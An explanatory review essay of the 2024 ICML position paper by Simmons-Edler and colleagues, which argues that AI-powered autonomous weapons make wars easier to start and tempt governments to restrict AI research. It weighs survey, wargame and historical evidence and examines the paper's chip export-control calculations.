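# "AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research": the 2024 position paper by Simmons-Edler, Badman, Longpre and Rajan

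## What is the paper, and what does it claim?

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), by Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, is an academic paper about how international politics and science change when armies let software choose and attack targets. The authors argue that such weapons replace soldiers, so a government that goes to war loses fewer of its own people, meets less opposition at home and has less reason to hold back. They also argue that, because better artificial intelligence (AI) makes better weapons, governments will be tempted to restrict AI research in the name of national security. The authors think such restrictions would be a mistake.

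### Authors and venue

Riley Simmons-Edler, Ryan Badman and Kanaka Rajan are neuroscience researchers at Harvard Medical School and at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies both natural and artificial intelligence. Their co-author Shayne Longpre was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). All four know AI research first-hand, but much of the paper's argument concerns the politics of war, which has its own specialists. The group later added one such specialist, who teaches at the US Army War College, as a co-author of the 2025 sequel, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues).

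In a Harvard interview in August 2024, published as *The risks of artificial intelligence in weapons design* (Caruso, 2024), Rajan traced the idea for the paper to the spring of 2023. Public warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can, were then at a height, and they concerned versions that would far surpass humans. The paper partly responds to those warnings, which helps explain why it compares the dangers of AGI with those of autonomous weapons.

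The paper appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest annual meetings in the field, held in Vienna that July. It is on pages 45508–45524 of volume 235 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, where its title begins with the word "Position". ICML's programme lists it as an oral presentation, which most accepted papers do not get. According to the meeting's fact sheet (ICML, 2024), there were 144 oral presentations, compared with more than 2,600 papers in the main track and 75 position papers.

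A position paper argues for a view about what people should think or do, whereas an ordinary conference paper reports a new method or result. ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024. The programme chairs, Kolter, Heller and colleagues, explained in *ICML 2024* that many of the field's most important discussions were happening outside technical papers. In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, the track's chair, Wagstaff (2023), gave reviewers six criteria. Reviewers did not have to agree with a submission, but it had to take a clear position on a machine learning topic, support it with reasoning and evidence, and show that the topic mattered. It also had to be likely to prompt constructive discussion, be well written, and be put in the context of earlier work and events.

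Acceptance, then, is a sign that reviewers found the argument well made and worth hearing, not that they agreed with it. Nobody checked the paper's claims about war in the way a political science journal might have. The 2024 criteria did not require authors to address opposing views, but ICML's 2026 call requires an "Alternative Views" section that discusses credible positions opposed to the paper's own.

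### Which weapons the authors mean

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action. This definition is broad enough to include some very old technology, such as naval mines, which explode without anyone giving the order, and heat-seeking missiles, which steer themselves. In their sequel to the paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that critics have called the definition the United States put forward at the United Nations too broad for this reason. The 2024 paper is mainly about a narrower class of weapons. In the slides for their ICML talk, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe AWS as weapons that can make decisions autonomously, "in particular, using machine learning". Machine learning is the technique behind nearly all present-day AI. Engineers train a program on many examples until it can recognise, say, tanks in new pictures,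 rather than writing out the rules for recognising them.

The Israeli Harpy, one of the paper's examples, helps show what machine learning adds. It is a loitering munition, a single-use drone that circles an area, finds a target and crashes into it with an explosive. The Harpy dates from the late 1980s and targets radar stations, which a fairly simple tracking device can find by the signals they emit. Lorries and infantrymen emit no such signal, and their appearance changes with the angle and the light. A weapon that finds them by itself needs something like image recognition, which machine learning has made inexpensive. The authors' 2025 sequel classes the Harpy as a conventional weapon because its simple tracking behaves predictably.

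The other examples are more recent. The Russian company ZALA makes the Lancet, a loitering munition used against vehicles, and the Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a smaller one used against people. The American company Kratos is developing the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed aircraft of about 2,500 kilograms, as a "wingman" to accompany crewed fighters. The Estonian company Milrem builds the THeMIS, a ground vehicle that can carry weapons. Boeing's Orca is a long-range uncrewed submarine.

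These machines were at different stages when the authors wrote. A table of military AI systems in their sequel, based on public data from 2019 to 2024, lists the Lancet, the Kargu and the THeMIS as deployed, the Orca as demonstrated and the Valkyrie as still in development. But a deployed weapon does not necessarily choose its own targets, and the authors admit in the 2024 paper that public data on how autonomous these systems are remain vague. In the sequel, they write that the Lancet "reportedly" has AI-based targeting, and that the THeMIS steers itself but only "potentially" finds its own targets.

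Secrecy presumably makes it harder to tell how much autonomy weapons have, as does advertising, since manufacturers gain by making their products sound clever. Autonomy is also often a setting. A loitering munition may switch, depending on the mission, between a mode in which a person approves the strike and one in which the software carries it out, and film of the explosion looks the same either way. Outside observers can count drones, but to measure how far autonomy has gone they would need to count the attacks in which no human made the decision, which is much harder.

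The survey is good evidence for the modest claim that several countries have built machines that could run self-targeting software, and that some of these machines have been used in war. It is weaker evidence for the abstract's statement that machine learning is "already enabling" AWS to stand in for soldiers in many battlefield roles, since a Lancet replaces an artillery shell at least as much as it replaces a gunner. The paper's case depends more on what armies want than on what they had achieved by 2024, and there is less doubt about what they want. The authors' slides borrow a picture from the US Army's 2017 strategy for robotic systems and summarize the aim as removing human soldiers from the active battlefield. Another slide shows that the ambition is not new by placing a page from a San Antonio newspaper of July 1935 beside a 2024 photograph of a four-legged robot.

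The paper does not cover cyber weapons or weapons in space. This keeps the subject manageable, but it leaves out a useful comparison. A state can already use a cyberattack to hurt a rival without putting its own soldiers in danger, so the record of cyber conflict might have offered a test of the authors' reasoning about war.

### What the authors grant to their opponents

Most objections to autonomous weapons are about how the weapons behave. The software may mistake a farmer for a fighter, and nobody may be answerable when it does. The human who is supposed to approve each strike may click "yes" all day without looking. Defenders of the weapons usually reply that engineering and training can fix these problems, and that human soldiers make terrible mistakes too.

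Simmons-Edler and colleagues set this dispute aside. They grant, for the sake of argument, that armies will use autonomous weapons in line with existing military ethics, and that the weapons will kill no more civilians than ordinary warfare does. They argue that the weapons would still do harm, because a government that can fight without losing its own soldiers will find war easier to choose, however accurate its machines are. The slides include a note that this argument is independent of worries about human oversight and civilian deaths, which "also matter".

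This assumption is a shrewd way to set up the case. If it is false and the weapons kill indiscriminately, the world is worse than the paper supposes and its conclusion still stands. If it is true, the usual defence of the weapons doesn't answer the argument. Progress on accuracy might even make matters worse on this view, because governments will be happier to use a weapon that works well and causes few scandals.

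But by setting aside the misidentified farmer, the authors give up the part of the subject where evidence is easiest to picture and perhaps to collect. The first half of the paper's thesis then depends on a claim about how governments and voters respond to casualties. It may be significant that the 2025 sequel, by contrast, dwells on weapons that fail, such as targeting software trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, or a border patrol robot that mistakes warning shots for an attack.

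### The comparison with artificial general intelligence

The authors say that the danger from AWS is nearer than the danger from superintelligent AGI because it "requires fewer assumptions about the course of technological development". In 2024, worrying about superintelligence meant assuming that researchers would build a system far more capable than any that existed, and that they would fail to control it. The concern about AWS assumes only that armies will keep fitting existing kinds of software to existing kinds of vehicle. According to the ICML slides, such weapons can run on small onboard processors and don't need a data centre.

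This seems right as a claim about technology, but it doesn't follow that the argument needs fewer assumptions overall. It also depends on several assumptions about politics: that soldiers' deaths restrain governments, that machines will replace enough soldiers to loosen that restraint, and that nothing else, such as cost or fear of retaliation, will take its place. Being familiar doesn't make these assumptions more certain, but history offers some evidence about them and very little about superintelligence.

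The authors add that AWS had received "comparatively little attention of late". Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons for years, and AI researchers had earlier cared about them a good deal. When researchers voted on the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 list of guidelines for AI, the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons came first. The authors noticed that AGI had since crowded the subject out. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, also calls the risks of AI-enabled warfare "under-studied and under-funded" in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*.

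Simmons-Edler and colleagues thus compare the two dangers and ask for more attention to the nearer one. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had earlier drawn a different lesson from the fact that autonomous weapons are nearer. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, addressed readers who worried mainly about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or whole future, and who tended to think autonomous weapons a side issue. Aguirre answered that the weapons come first, so agreeing on limits for them is practice for doing the same with AGI. Both technologies invite a race between rival states, involve secrecy and may behave in ways their makers did not foresee. Aguirre argued that if governments cannot agree to limit weapons that most people dislike,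 they are unlikely to agree on limits for AGI.

The analogy is reasonable, but it depends on who builds AGI. If commercial companies build it first and armies play a minor role, a treaty between armies may be poor practice for governing AGI.

Aguirre also argued that some of the weapons could themselves cause a catastrophe. Very small armed drones might cost $100 each to mass-produce. If half of them fail and delivery doubles the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, or $400 per person, which is far less than developing a nuclear bomb. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, which uses a nickname for such drones, concludes that drone swarms are unlikely to be an existential risk on their own. It lists conditions for even a lesser global catastrophe, including drones that cost less than a dollar each, defences that lag behind, and a long delay before AGI arrives. Simmons-Edler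 and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the weapons themselves causing such a catastrophe. They are concerned about machines that replace soldiers, including those that attack tanks and bases, which Aguirre considered less worrying.

Both arguments concern the likelihood of war, and Aguirre compared the expected deaths from a war fought by humans with those from one fought by machines. Suppose a war fought by humans would kill N soldiers and has a probability P of growing into a nuclear war that kills M people. The expected number of deaths is N + PM. If machines replace the soldiers and the probability of nuclear war rises to Q, the expected number becomes QM. The machines therefore cause more expected deaths whenever Q − P is greater than N/M. (Aguirre mistakenly gives the difference between the two totals as (Q − P)(M − N) instead of (Q − P)M − N, but this doesn't change the conclusion.)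 If the war would kill 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the low end of Aguirre's range, raising the probability of nuclear war by 1 in 20,000 would offset all the soldiers' lives saved.

This calculation explains why someone might oppose even a weapon that spares both soldiers and civilians. But it rests on the assumption that autonomous weapons raise the probability. If they lowered it by one in 20,000, the same calculation would be an equally strong argument for them.

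## Do autonomous weapons make wars easier to start?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think autonomous weapons make wars easier to start, because a government that replaces soldiers with machines faces less opposition at home, especially over the deaths of its own soldiers. They support this with reasoning and other scholars' work, and present no data of their own.

The consequences depend on how evenly matched the countries are. A strong country could invade a much weaker one (a non-peer adversary) with few losses and little protest at home. The weaker country would find few enemy soldiers to kill, so it might turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians to hurt the invader. Between countries of similar strength (peer adversaries), each side may think it can safely shoot at the other's machines because nobody dies, but these clashes could grow into a larger war.

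Autonomous weapons could reduce the deaths in each war and still increase total deaths if they made wars frequent enough. Suppose the average war kills 10,000 people and autonomous weapons cut this to 2,000. Total deaths would then rise only if wars became more than five times as frequent. The paper doesn't estimate how much these weapons would reduce deaths per war or increase the number of wars, so it shows that total deaths could rise but not that they would.

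The threshold is probably much lower than five times for wars between unequal opponents. Machines spare the soldiers of the side that owns them, and in such wars most of the dead are usually on the other side. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 dead are the attacker's soldiers, and machines save them all. Even if the machines kill no more civilians than soldiers would, as the authors assume, the war still kills 9,000 people. About 11 percent more wars would then cancel the gain.

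### Do people support an attack more when their own soldiers are safe?

Political scientists have studied this with survey experiments. They describe an imaginary military operation to many people, vary a detail at random and compare the answers. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, asked 1,000 American adults to imagine being Secretary of Defense and choose between two proposed attacks. Each person did this five times, which gave 10,000 descriptions. The attacks varied in weapon, target, purpose, chance of success, risk to civilians and the opinion of allies or international organisations.

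People, Democrats and Republicans alike, were less likely to choose an attack by ground troops than one by drones. But Walsh and Schulzke found no statistically significant difference between drones and aircraft with a crew of two. They suggest that Americans have got used to enemies who can rarely shoot a plane down. If so, replacing pilots with software would do little to make an air campaign more politically acceptable, and the argument is strongest for machines that could replace ground troops.

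Even the preference for drones over ground troops may be partly an artefact of people's guesses about the mission. Someone who reads that a government has chosen drones may guess, for example, that the mission would be unusually dangerous for soldiers. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three new experiments that tried to prevent such guesses by leading people to believe that the weather had decided whether the attack would use drones or troops. Support for the two kinds of attack then did not differ. This counts against the argument, because the drones still kept soldiers out of danger.

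In 2022, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about a plan to attack al Qaeda bases in Yemen (*Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, 2025). One group read that paratroopers would attack, another that drones would, and a third that drones would attack with no risk to their country's personnel. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the plan and how likely it was to kill any of their country's personnel.

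| Description of the attack | Support | Perceived likelihood of own deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones, with a reminder that no personnel are at risk | 4.06 | 3.46 |

Perceived danger fell by 1.6 points from the first row to the last, but support rose by only 0.3. The reminder made people think the attack was safer without significantly raising their support. The difference in support between paratroopers and drones alone has an effect size (Cohen's d, the gap divided by the typical spread of answers) of 0.11. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read about drones would be more supportive about 53 times in 100. Alparone and colleagues call the effect "rather small and potentially negligible", and in Germany it was not statistically significant.

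Information about the people hit by the strikes mattered more. Support fell after a warning that drone strikes had often killed civilians (effect size 0.27) and after a warning that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists (0.23). This suggests that a government would gain more public support from weapons that seem accurate than from weapons that keep its soldiers safe.

There is evidence that people prefer drones to ground troops, but the preference is modest and its cause is uncertain. Walsh and Schulzke, like Alparone and colleagues, asked about single attacks, mostly for purposes many people would think legitimate, such as hitting terrorist bases or stopping a genocide. People might answer quite differently about a war of aggression.

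### From public support to a decision for war

Surveys of voters are only indirect evidence about when governments go to war, because voters don't order attacks. But leaders do seem to share the preference. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies that found American presidents and national security officials more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. They have good reason to be, since losing a drone can draw far less attention than losing a pilot. When the American pilot Scott O'Grady went down over Bosnia in 1995 and evaded capture for six days, it was a major news story. The loss of a Predator drone there the same summer was not covered nearly as much.

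The American campaign in Pakistan is probably better evidence than any survey. From 2004 the United States used drones against militants in Pakistan, although it was not officially at war there. Walsh and Schulzke count at most four strikes a year before 2008, about 36 in 2008 and about 122 in 2010. Presidents of both parties ordered the strikes, and Congress raised few objections. It would probably have objected more to 122 raids by American soldiers. Still, the United States was already fighting across the border in Afghanistan, and air strikes are well short of an invasion.

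The argument also needs a government that fears its own casualties. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with human soldiers and kept fighting for years despite very heavy losses. Machines can't remove a restraint that was weak to begin with, so they might change the behaviour of democracies more than that of dictatorships. (Even a dictator has to find recruits, though.)

All this evidence is about drones with human pilots, and critics can fairly object that these are not autonomous weapons. Autonomy would hardly make soldiers safer, since a pilot thousands of miles away is already out of danger, but it could allow a much larger force. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that ten thousand remotely piloted drones need ten thousand pilots, whereas one person could launch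 a swarm of a hundred autonomous ones. A government can already carry out raids by remote control without risking its people, and autonomy might allow it to fight a whole war that way. The drone experiments provide little guidance about wars on that scale.

Scharre doubts that armies will get that far. Short-range radio links are easier to protect than long-range ones, so some of the people directing the machines will probably have to stay near the front. Scharre also recalls that the inventor of the Gatling gun, an early machine gun, hoped faster firing would mean fewer soldiers on the battlefield. Machine guns later contributed to the enormous casualties of the First World War.

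### Wars against weaker opponents

The idea that states are more likely to go to war when they expect to lose less by fighting comes from bargaining theory, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the stronger would win a war 60 percent of the time, and fighting would cause each side losses equivalent to 20. The stronger state can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from a war, and the weaker one 40 − 20 = 20. Both therefore prefer peace if the stronger state gets between 40 and 80. Now suppose machines cut the stronger state's losses to 5. It can then expect 55 from a war, so both prefer peace only if it gets between 55 and 80.

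A deal is still possible, but with less room for error, states that misjudge each other's strength are more likely to fail to reach one. Software may make such misjudgements more common. Rivals can count each other's tanks, but Scharre points out that they can't easily compare their swarming algorithms without fighting. He also gives the counterargument that better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder. American intelligence detected Russia's preparations for the 2022 invasion, but Russia still invaded.

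The calculation also suggests that part of the effect may be that the weaker state concedes more without a war. In *Blood and robots*, a theoretical paper on automation and political violence, Gartzke (2019) similarly predicts that conflict will become more frequent and less decisive, but writes that automation may change where conflicts happen more than how many there are, as some weaker states concede without fighting and strong ones use force in places they once thought not worth the trouble. If that is right, a count of wars would miss much of the harm.

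Gartzke, like Simmons-Edler and colleagues, expects a weaker side that faces only machines to have a stronger reason to attack civilians or allies elsewhere. It can't push the other side to withdraw by killing its soldiers on the battlefield. In 1993 a Somali warlord's forces killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu, and President Clinton then withdrew US troops from Somalia. The argument is plausible, but it rests on analogy with earlier wars between unequal opponents.

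The argument is also in tension with itself. If invading a country with robots could lead to terrorism at home, a government that foresaw this might hold back. Simmons-Edler and colleagues best answer this in their abstract, where they write that the machines reduce the "upfront" human cost. Leaders often care more about the losses they expect in the first month than about an attack that may come years later.

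Defenders can use machines too. Scharre thinks that cheap drones help weaker forces more than stronger ones, and gives the example of Ukraine, which spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Drones over the front also make it hard to gather troops for an assault without the enemy noticing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to spread widely, which is hard to reconcile with their picture of weaker nations that have none. But a weaker state may still have far fewer of them, and it could lose an advantage in motivation. Scharre describes, without endorsing, an argument by the scholar Kenneth Payne that people defending their homeland tend to fight harder than invaders, and that this matters less when machines do the fighting.

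### Crises between equals

Sending a machine into a dispute changes several decisions. In a survey experiment on experts and the public, reported in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017) asked separately about three of them: sending an aircraft into a contested area, shooting down another country's aircraft there, and escalating after losing one's own. Half the respondents read about a drone and half about a crewed aircraft. Separating the decisions is useful because drones could make the first two easier and the third less likely.

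Lin-Greenberg tested the third with wargames, exercises in which people act out decisions in an imaginary crisis. The 28 participants, all with military experience, formed seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and three that they had lost a crewed plane and its crew of four. None of the drone teams proposed military strikes, and one concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that had lost a crew proposed strikes.

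Seven teams is a very small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers and again found that they responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even if the pilot had been rescued. Real events fit the pattern. Russia publicly ignored it when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a Russian jet the next month. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

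This is the best evidence against the paper's account of peer conflict, but it doesn't cover how often incidents happen. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that people may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect no retaliation. In *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article from MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences, he says that states are also more willing to use drones in disputes. So there may be more incidents, each less dangerous.

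Drones could raise or lower the overall risk of war. Suppose two rivals have two clashes a year between crewed aircraft, each with a 2 percent chance of starting a war. The yearly risk is about 4 percent. If drones raise the number of clashes to six but cut the chance to 0.5 percent each, the risk falls to about 3 percent. With twelve such clashes, it rises to about 6 percent. The wargames suggest that drones make clashes more frequent and each clash less likely to start a war, but they don't show how large either change would be.

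Autonomy could also weaken the restraint that Lin-Greenberg found. The teams in the wargames had half an hour to discuss what to do, and they knew the other side had meant to fire. Scharre worries about machines that react to each other too fast for people to intervene, and about a government that can't tell whether a rival's machine attacked on purpose. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves without starting a war and trust them to work out what that means, but Scharre is less sure that software would understand the consequences.

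### Wars with fewer witnesses

Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that an army of machines has fewer people who could report a war crime. Journalists find it harder to see what is happening, and political leaders may not learn that a weapon performs badly.

The drone campaign in Pakistan gives this some support. Pakistan's government at first claimed responsibility for an American strike in June 2004 that killed a Taliban leader and two boys. Walsh and Schulzke cite estimates by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, that roughly 420 strikes killed between 2,476 and 3,989 people, 11 to 39 percent of them civilians. One American official complained that colleagues "count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

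Remoteness and official secrecy explain part of this, and soldiers on the ground can hide crimes too. Machines may leave better evidence, since they can record everything their sensors pick up, but the army that owns them usually controls the recordings. Secrecy also has a benefit that the authors don't consider. Lin-Greenberg notes that a government can keep quiet about a lost drone more easily than about a dead or captured pilot, which may help it avoid retaliating.

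### How such a war would end

A war usually ends when one side decides that it would lose too much by continuing. Gartzke argues that machines make this harder to judge, because a country that risks only robots reveals little about how much it cares. The side whose robots lose can refuse to give in and build more. One or both sides will then be tempted to attack people, as Britain and the United States did when they bombed cities in the Second World War.

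Scharre draws much the same conclusion from Ukraine, where the war became partly a contest over who would bear more suffering for longer. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the "ugly reality" is probably that "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end". This is a judgement about politics, and no war between robot armies has yet tested it. But if it is right, it is too optimistic to assume that deaths per war would fall from 10,000 to 2,000, because a war that began with few deaths might go on until enough people had died to make one side stop.

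## Does military AI endanger open AI research?

The paper's second argument is about how military adoption of autonomous weapons would affect science. In 2024 only a few countries had such weapons, and no country's defence depended on them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected this to change, "possibly within 5-10 years". Machine learning would then be a defence technology, and armies might be as interested as warehouse owners in a new method for steering warehouse robots.

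Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the countries with the best researchers, data and chip factories would try to keep their lead. These countries could limit chip exports, censor papers, divide up knowledge so that few people see all of it, or refuse visas to foreign scientists. In their slides, the authors compare this with nuclear science in the Cold War. They list four trends that had begun by 2024 and predict more of each: visa restrictions on machine learning researchers, export controls on chips, programmes that merge civilian and military research, and military funding for research with both civilian and military applications.

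A forecast that existing trends will continue is fairly safe, and governments might tighten these rules for reasons unrelated to weapons. Growing restrictions are therefore weak evidence for the paper unless autonomous weapons are part of the reason for them.

### Why the authors think restrictions would fail

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the restrictions would damage research without stopping the weapons from spreading. They say researchers working on driverless cars and image recognition have already developed the methods needed to build, for example, a tracked robot that drives itself, spots enemy soldiers and shoots at them. Combining these methods takes substantial engineering, but companies all over the world employ people who can do it. Most of the software is free to download and already on millions of computers, so a government can't lock it away as it can uranium and enrichment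 plants.

This argument is convincing about whether other countries will get autonomous weapons, but less so about how good those weapons will be. The authors' slides say that a country with better machine learning models than its rivals will have an edge in war. If so, a government might be happy with restrictions that only keep its rivals two years behind. To show that such restrictions are futile, the authors would need to show that the restrictions cause no useful delay.

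Restricting people can also backfire. The paper gives the example of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who worked in the United States and came under suspicion early in the Cold War. The United States deported him in 1955, and he became the father of China's rocket programme. The paper calls today's visa bans on Chinese researchers "pointlessly cruel" as well as ineffective.

Qian's story is a strong argument against expelling experts, but a weaker one against refusing entry to students, who haven't yet learned anything in America that they could take home. But many foreign students stay after their degrees, so a country that turns them away loses researchers it would have kept.

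Simmons-Edler and colleagues would rather protect military datasets and trained weapon models. A program that recognises cats and bicycles needs different pictures to learn to recognise a camouflaged tank from above, and armies own most of those pictures. The authors expect the quality of such data to limit the weapons more than access to algorithms will. Armies already know how to keep secrets, so they could guard this data without restricting universities.

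The models would be harder to guard than the data, because a weapon that chooses its own targets has to carry its model. If the enemy recovers an unexploded loitering munition, they get the model too, unless the designers have encrypted it well.

### The chip calculation

Governments have mostly tried to slow the spread of AI by restricting chips. The American company Shield AI makes the V-Bat, a 57-kilogram drone that can fly in a swarm. Its published specifications match the Jetson Orin NX, an Nvidia computer module smaller than a playing card. The paper gives the module's speed as 100 TOPS (trillion operations per second) and the threshold for American export controls as 4,800 TOPS, which it describes as more than 48 times higher.

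This comparison mixes two units. The authors cite a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the figure of 4,800 is a limit on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is calculated like this:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying that rate by the bit length makes different chips comparable. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 TOPS at 8 bits, or with 300 TOPS at 16 bits.

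The rule also counts only "dense" operations, in which the chip does every multiplication. The advertised 100 TOPS is a "sparse" figure, which assumes the chip can skip many multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. NVIDIA's data sheet (2026) gives the dense figure as 50 TOPS at 8 bits. The module's TPP is therefore 50 × 8 = 400, and the gap is 4,800 ÷ 400 = 12. Leaving out the bit length made the gap look eight times too large, and using the sparse figure halved it, so the two mistakes partly cancel out.

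A twelvefold gap still supports the authors' conclusion, because the V-Bat's computer is far below the threshold and the rule's lower thresholds apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. The module does fall under a separate, lighter control that starts at 8 TOPS. The authors add that Samsung makes the module with a 2018 manufacturing process, and that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC already advertises a more advanced one. Russia's Lancet carries an older Nvidia module despite heavy sanctions. Even BIS conceded, in reply to a public comment, that some Chinese weapons may not need the most advanced chips.

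But robots' computers are getting faster. The table compares several Nvidia modules with the 2023 threshold. Its figures come from the data sheet above, Nvidia's website for the AGX Orin, and Nvidia's data sheet for the newer Thor series (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Module | Dense operations (trillions per second) | Bits | TPP | Share of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin NX 16GB | 50 | 8 | 400 | 8% |
| Orin NX 16GB, faster mode added in late 2024 | 78 | 8 | 624 | 13% |
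| AGX Orin 64GB | 138 | 8 | 1,104 | 23% |
| Thor T5000 | 1,035 | 4 | 4,140 | 86% |

A module only 16 percent faster than the T5000 would reach the threshold. The T5000 can draw up to 130 watts, which is a lot for a small drone but not for a vehicle. Even above the threshold, exporters can sell such a chip to China for civilian use under the 2023 rule if they notify BIS first and it doesn't object. Still, the paper's argument is strongest for weapons that use small, specialised models, and it will weaken if armies want much larger ones.

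### The case for restricting research

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He wanted governments to limit who can use very powerful AI systems, and to monitor and, if necessary, restrict the computing power and algorithms behind them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite this testimony among recent calls for "strict regulation, restriction, censorship, or requiring security clearances". They object that nobody has said clearly what needs regulating, and that a "paranoid response" could badly damage research.

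The complaint about vagueness is fair, but Bengio's testimony was mainly about future systems that might help someone make a biological weapon or that people might lose control of. Companies train the most capable systems on enormous numbers of data-centre chips, so the fact that a drone can run on a small chip is irrelevant to those risks. A restriction may be worth having because of them even if it fails to stop drones.

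BIS likewise justified the 2023 rule mainly by the chips' use in training large models. It mentioned "unmanned intelligent combat systems" and automatic target recognition, but in a list with hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks. The authors show that China can build self-targeting drones without the restricted chips, but not that it can train the best general models without them.

The paper also has an internal problem. The authors ask researchers to resist the use of large pretrained models in weapons. Such models are trained on huge amounts of data, and engineers can adapt them to many tasks. The authors think they would make it easier to build weapons that fight with no humans nearby, which is the use they most want to prevent. But these models also need the most computing power to train, so chip controls might slow down the weapons the authors fear most, even if the controls do nothing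 about the Lancet.

The authors could reply that armies can adapt large models that are already free to download. This is a good reply, but it also gives Bengio's side a reason to want limits on which models companies release.

Arguments about publishing dangerous research often depend on whether something else would stop a person from misusing it. *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?*, a collection of short essays by Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues (2026), includes one by a biosecurity researcher whose drug-design software could also design toxins. The researcher has decided to keep publishing, because a tool that only a few people have examined may not work when someone needs it. That decision assumes that the companies that make DNA and proteins to order will refuse dangerous orders. A similar safeguard for drones is harder to think of, since most of the parts are ordinary consumer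 goods.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept some restrictions. They want governments to regulate military datasets and work that is explicitly about autonomous weapons, but to leave basic research alone. This is a sensible distinction, though plenty of research will be hard to classify. A method that keeps a hundred warehouse robots from colliding is also useful for a swarm of armed drones, and its inventor may never have thought about weapons.

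### What the authors ask of universities, companies and researchers

Many universities require ethics training for researchers who take money from industry, and administrators oversee the funding. The authors say universities don't treat military money with the same caution, and think they should. They also want clear rules about which military projects are acceptable. They are worried about projects that lead quickly to deadlier weapons, but they do not ask universities to refuse military money. Armies have long paid for research with broad or indirect benefits, and the authors don't consider this a major threat to academic freedom.

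Military funding is only partly comparable to industry funding. Universities scrutinize industry funding largely because it can bias results, as when a drug company pays for a trial of its own drug. Research on a targeting system may produce unbiased results, and the worry is how they will be used. Disclosure rules would let the public know who paid for the research, but a university would still have to decide whether to do it.

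A closer model may be the Ethics and Society Review at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In the collection by Langlotz and colleagues, the humanities scholar Michele Elam explains that applicants for large grants must consider how their project might affect society and how they will reduce any harm. Elam also asks what such a review is worth if a president alone can decide what counts as legal use of AI.

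The authors ask universities and companies to say publicly how much military work they will do. They also want researchers to advise policymakers. They point out that protest has worked before. In 2018 Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract that could have made drone strikes more accurate, and the company gave up the contract.

### Chips, visas and publications since 2024

US chip controls have tightened and then loosened since the paper came out. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration required licences for advanced chips worldwide and introduced controls on the weights of closed AI models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a closed model's developer doesn't publish them. The Trump administration then declined to enforce at least some of the chip licence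 requirements, according to guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May.

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its rules on exporting advanced chips to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials stopped presuming that they would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a powerful data-centre chip, and began to judge each application separately. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that these chips would probably face a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the United States for testing. The authors' slides had predicted tighter chip controls, but this change loosened them. The government would be unlikely to allow and tax sales of these chips to a rival if it regarded them as it regards nuclear material.

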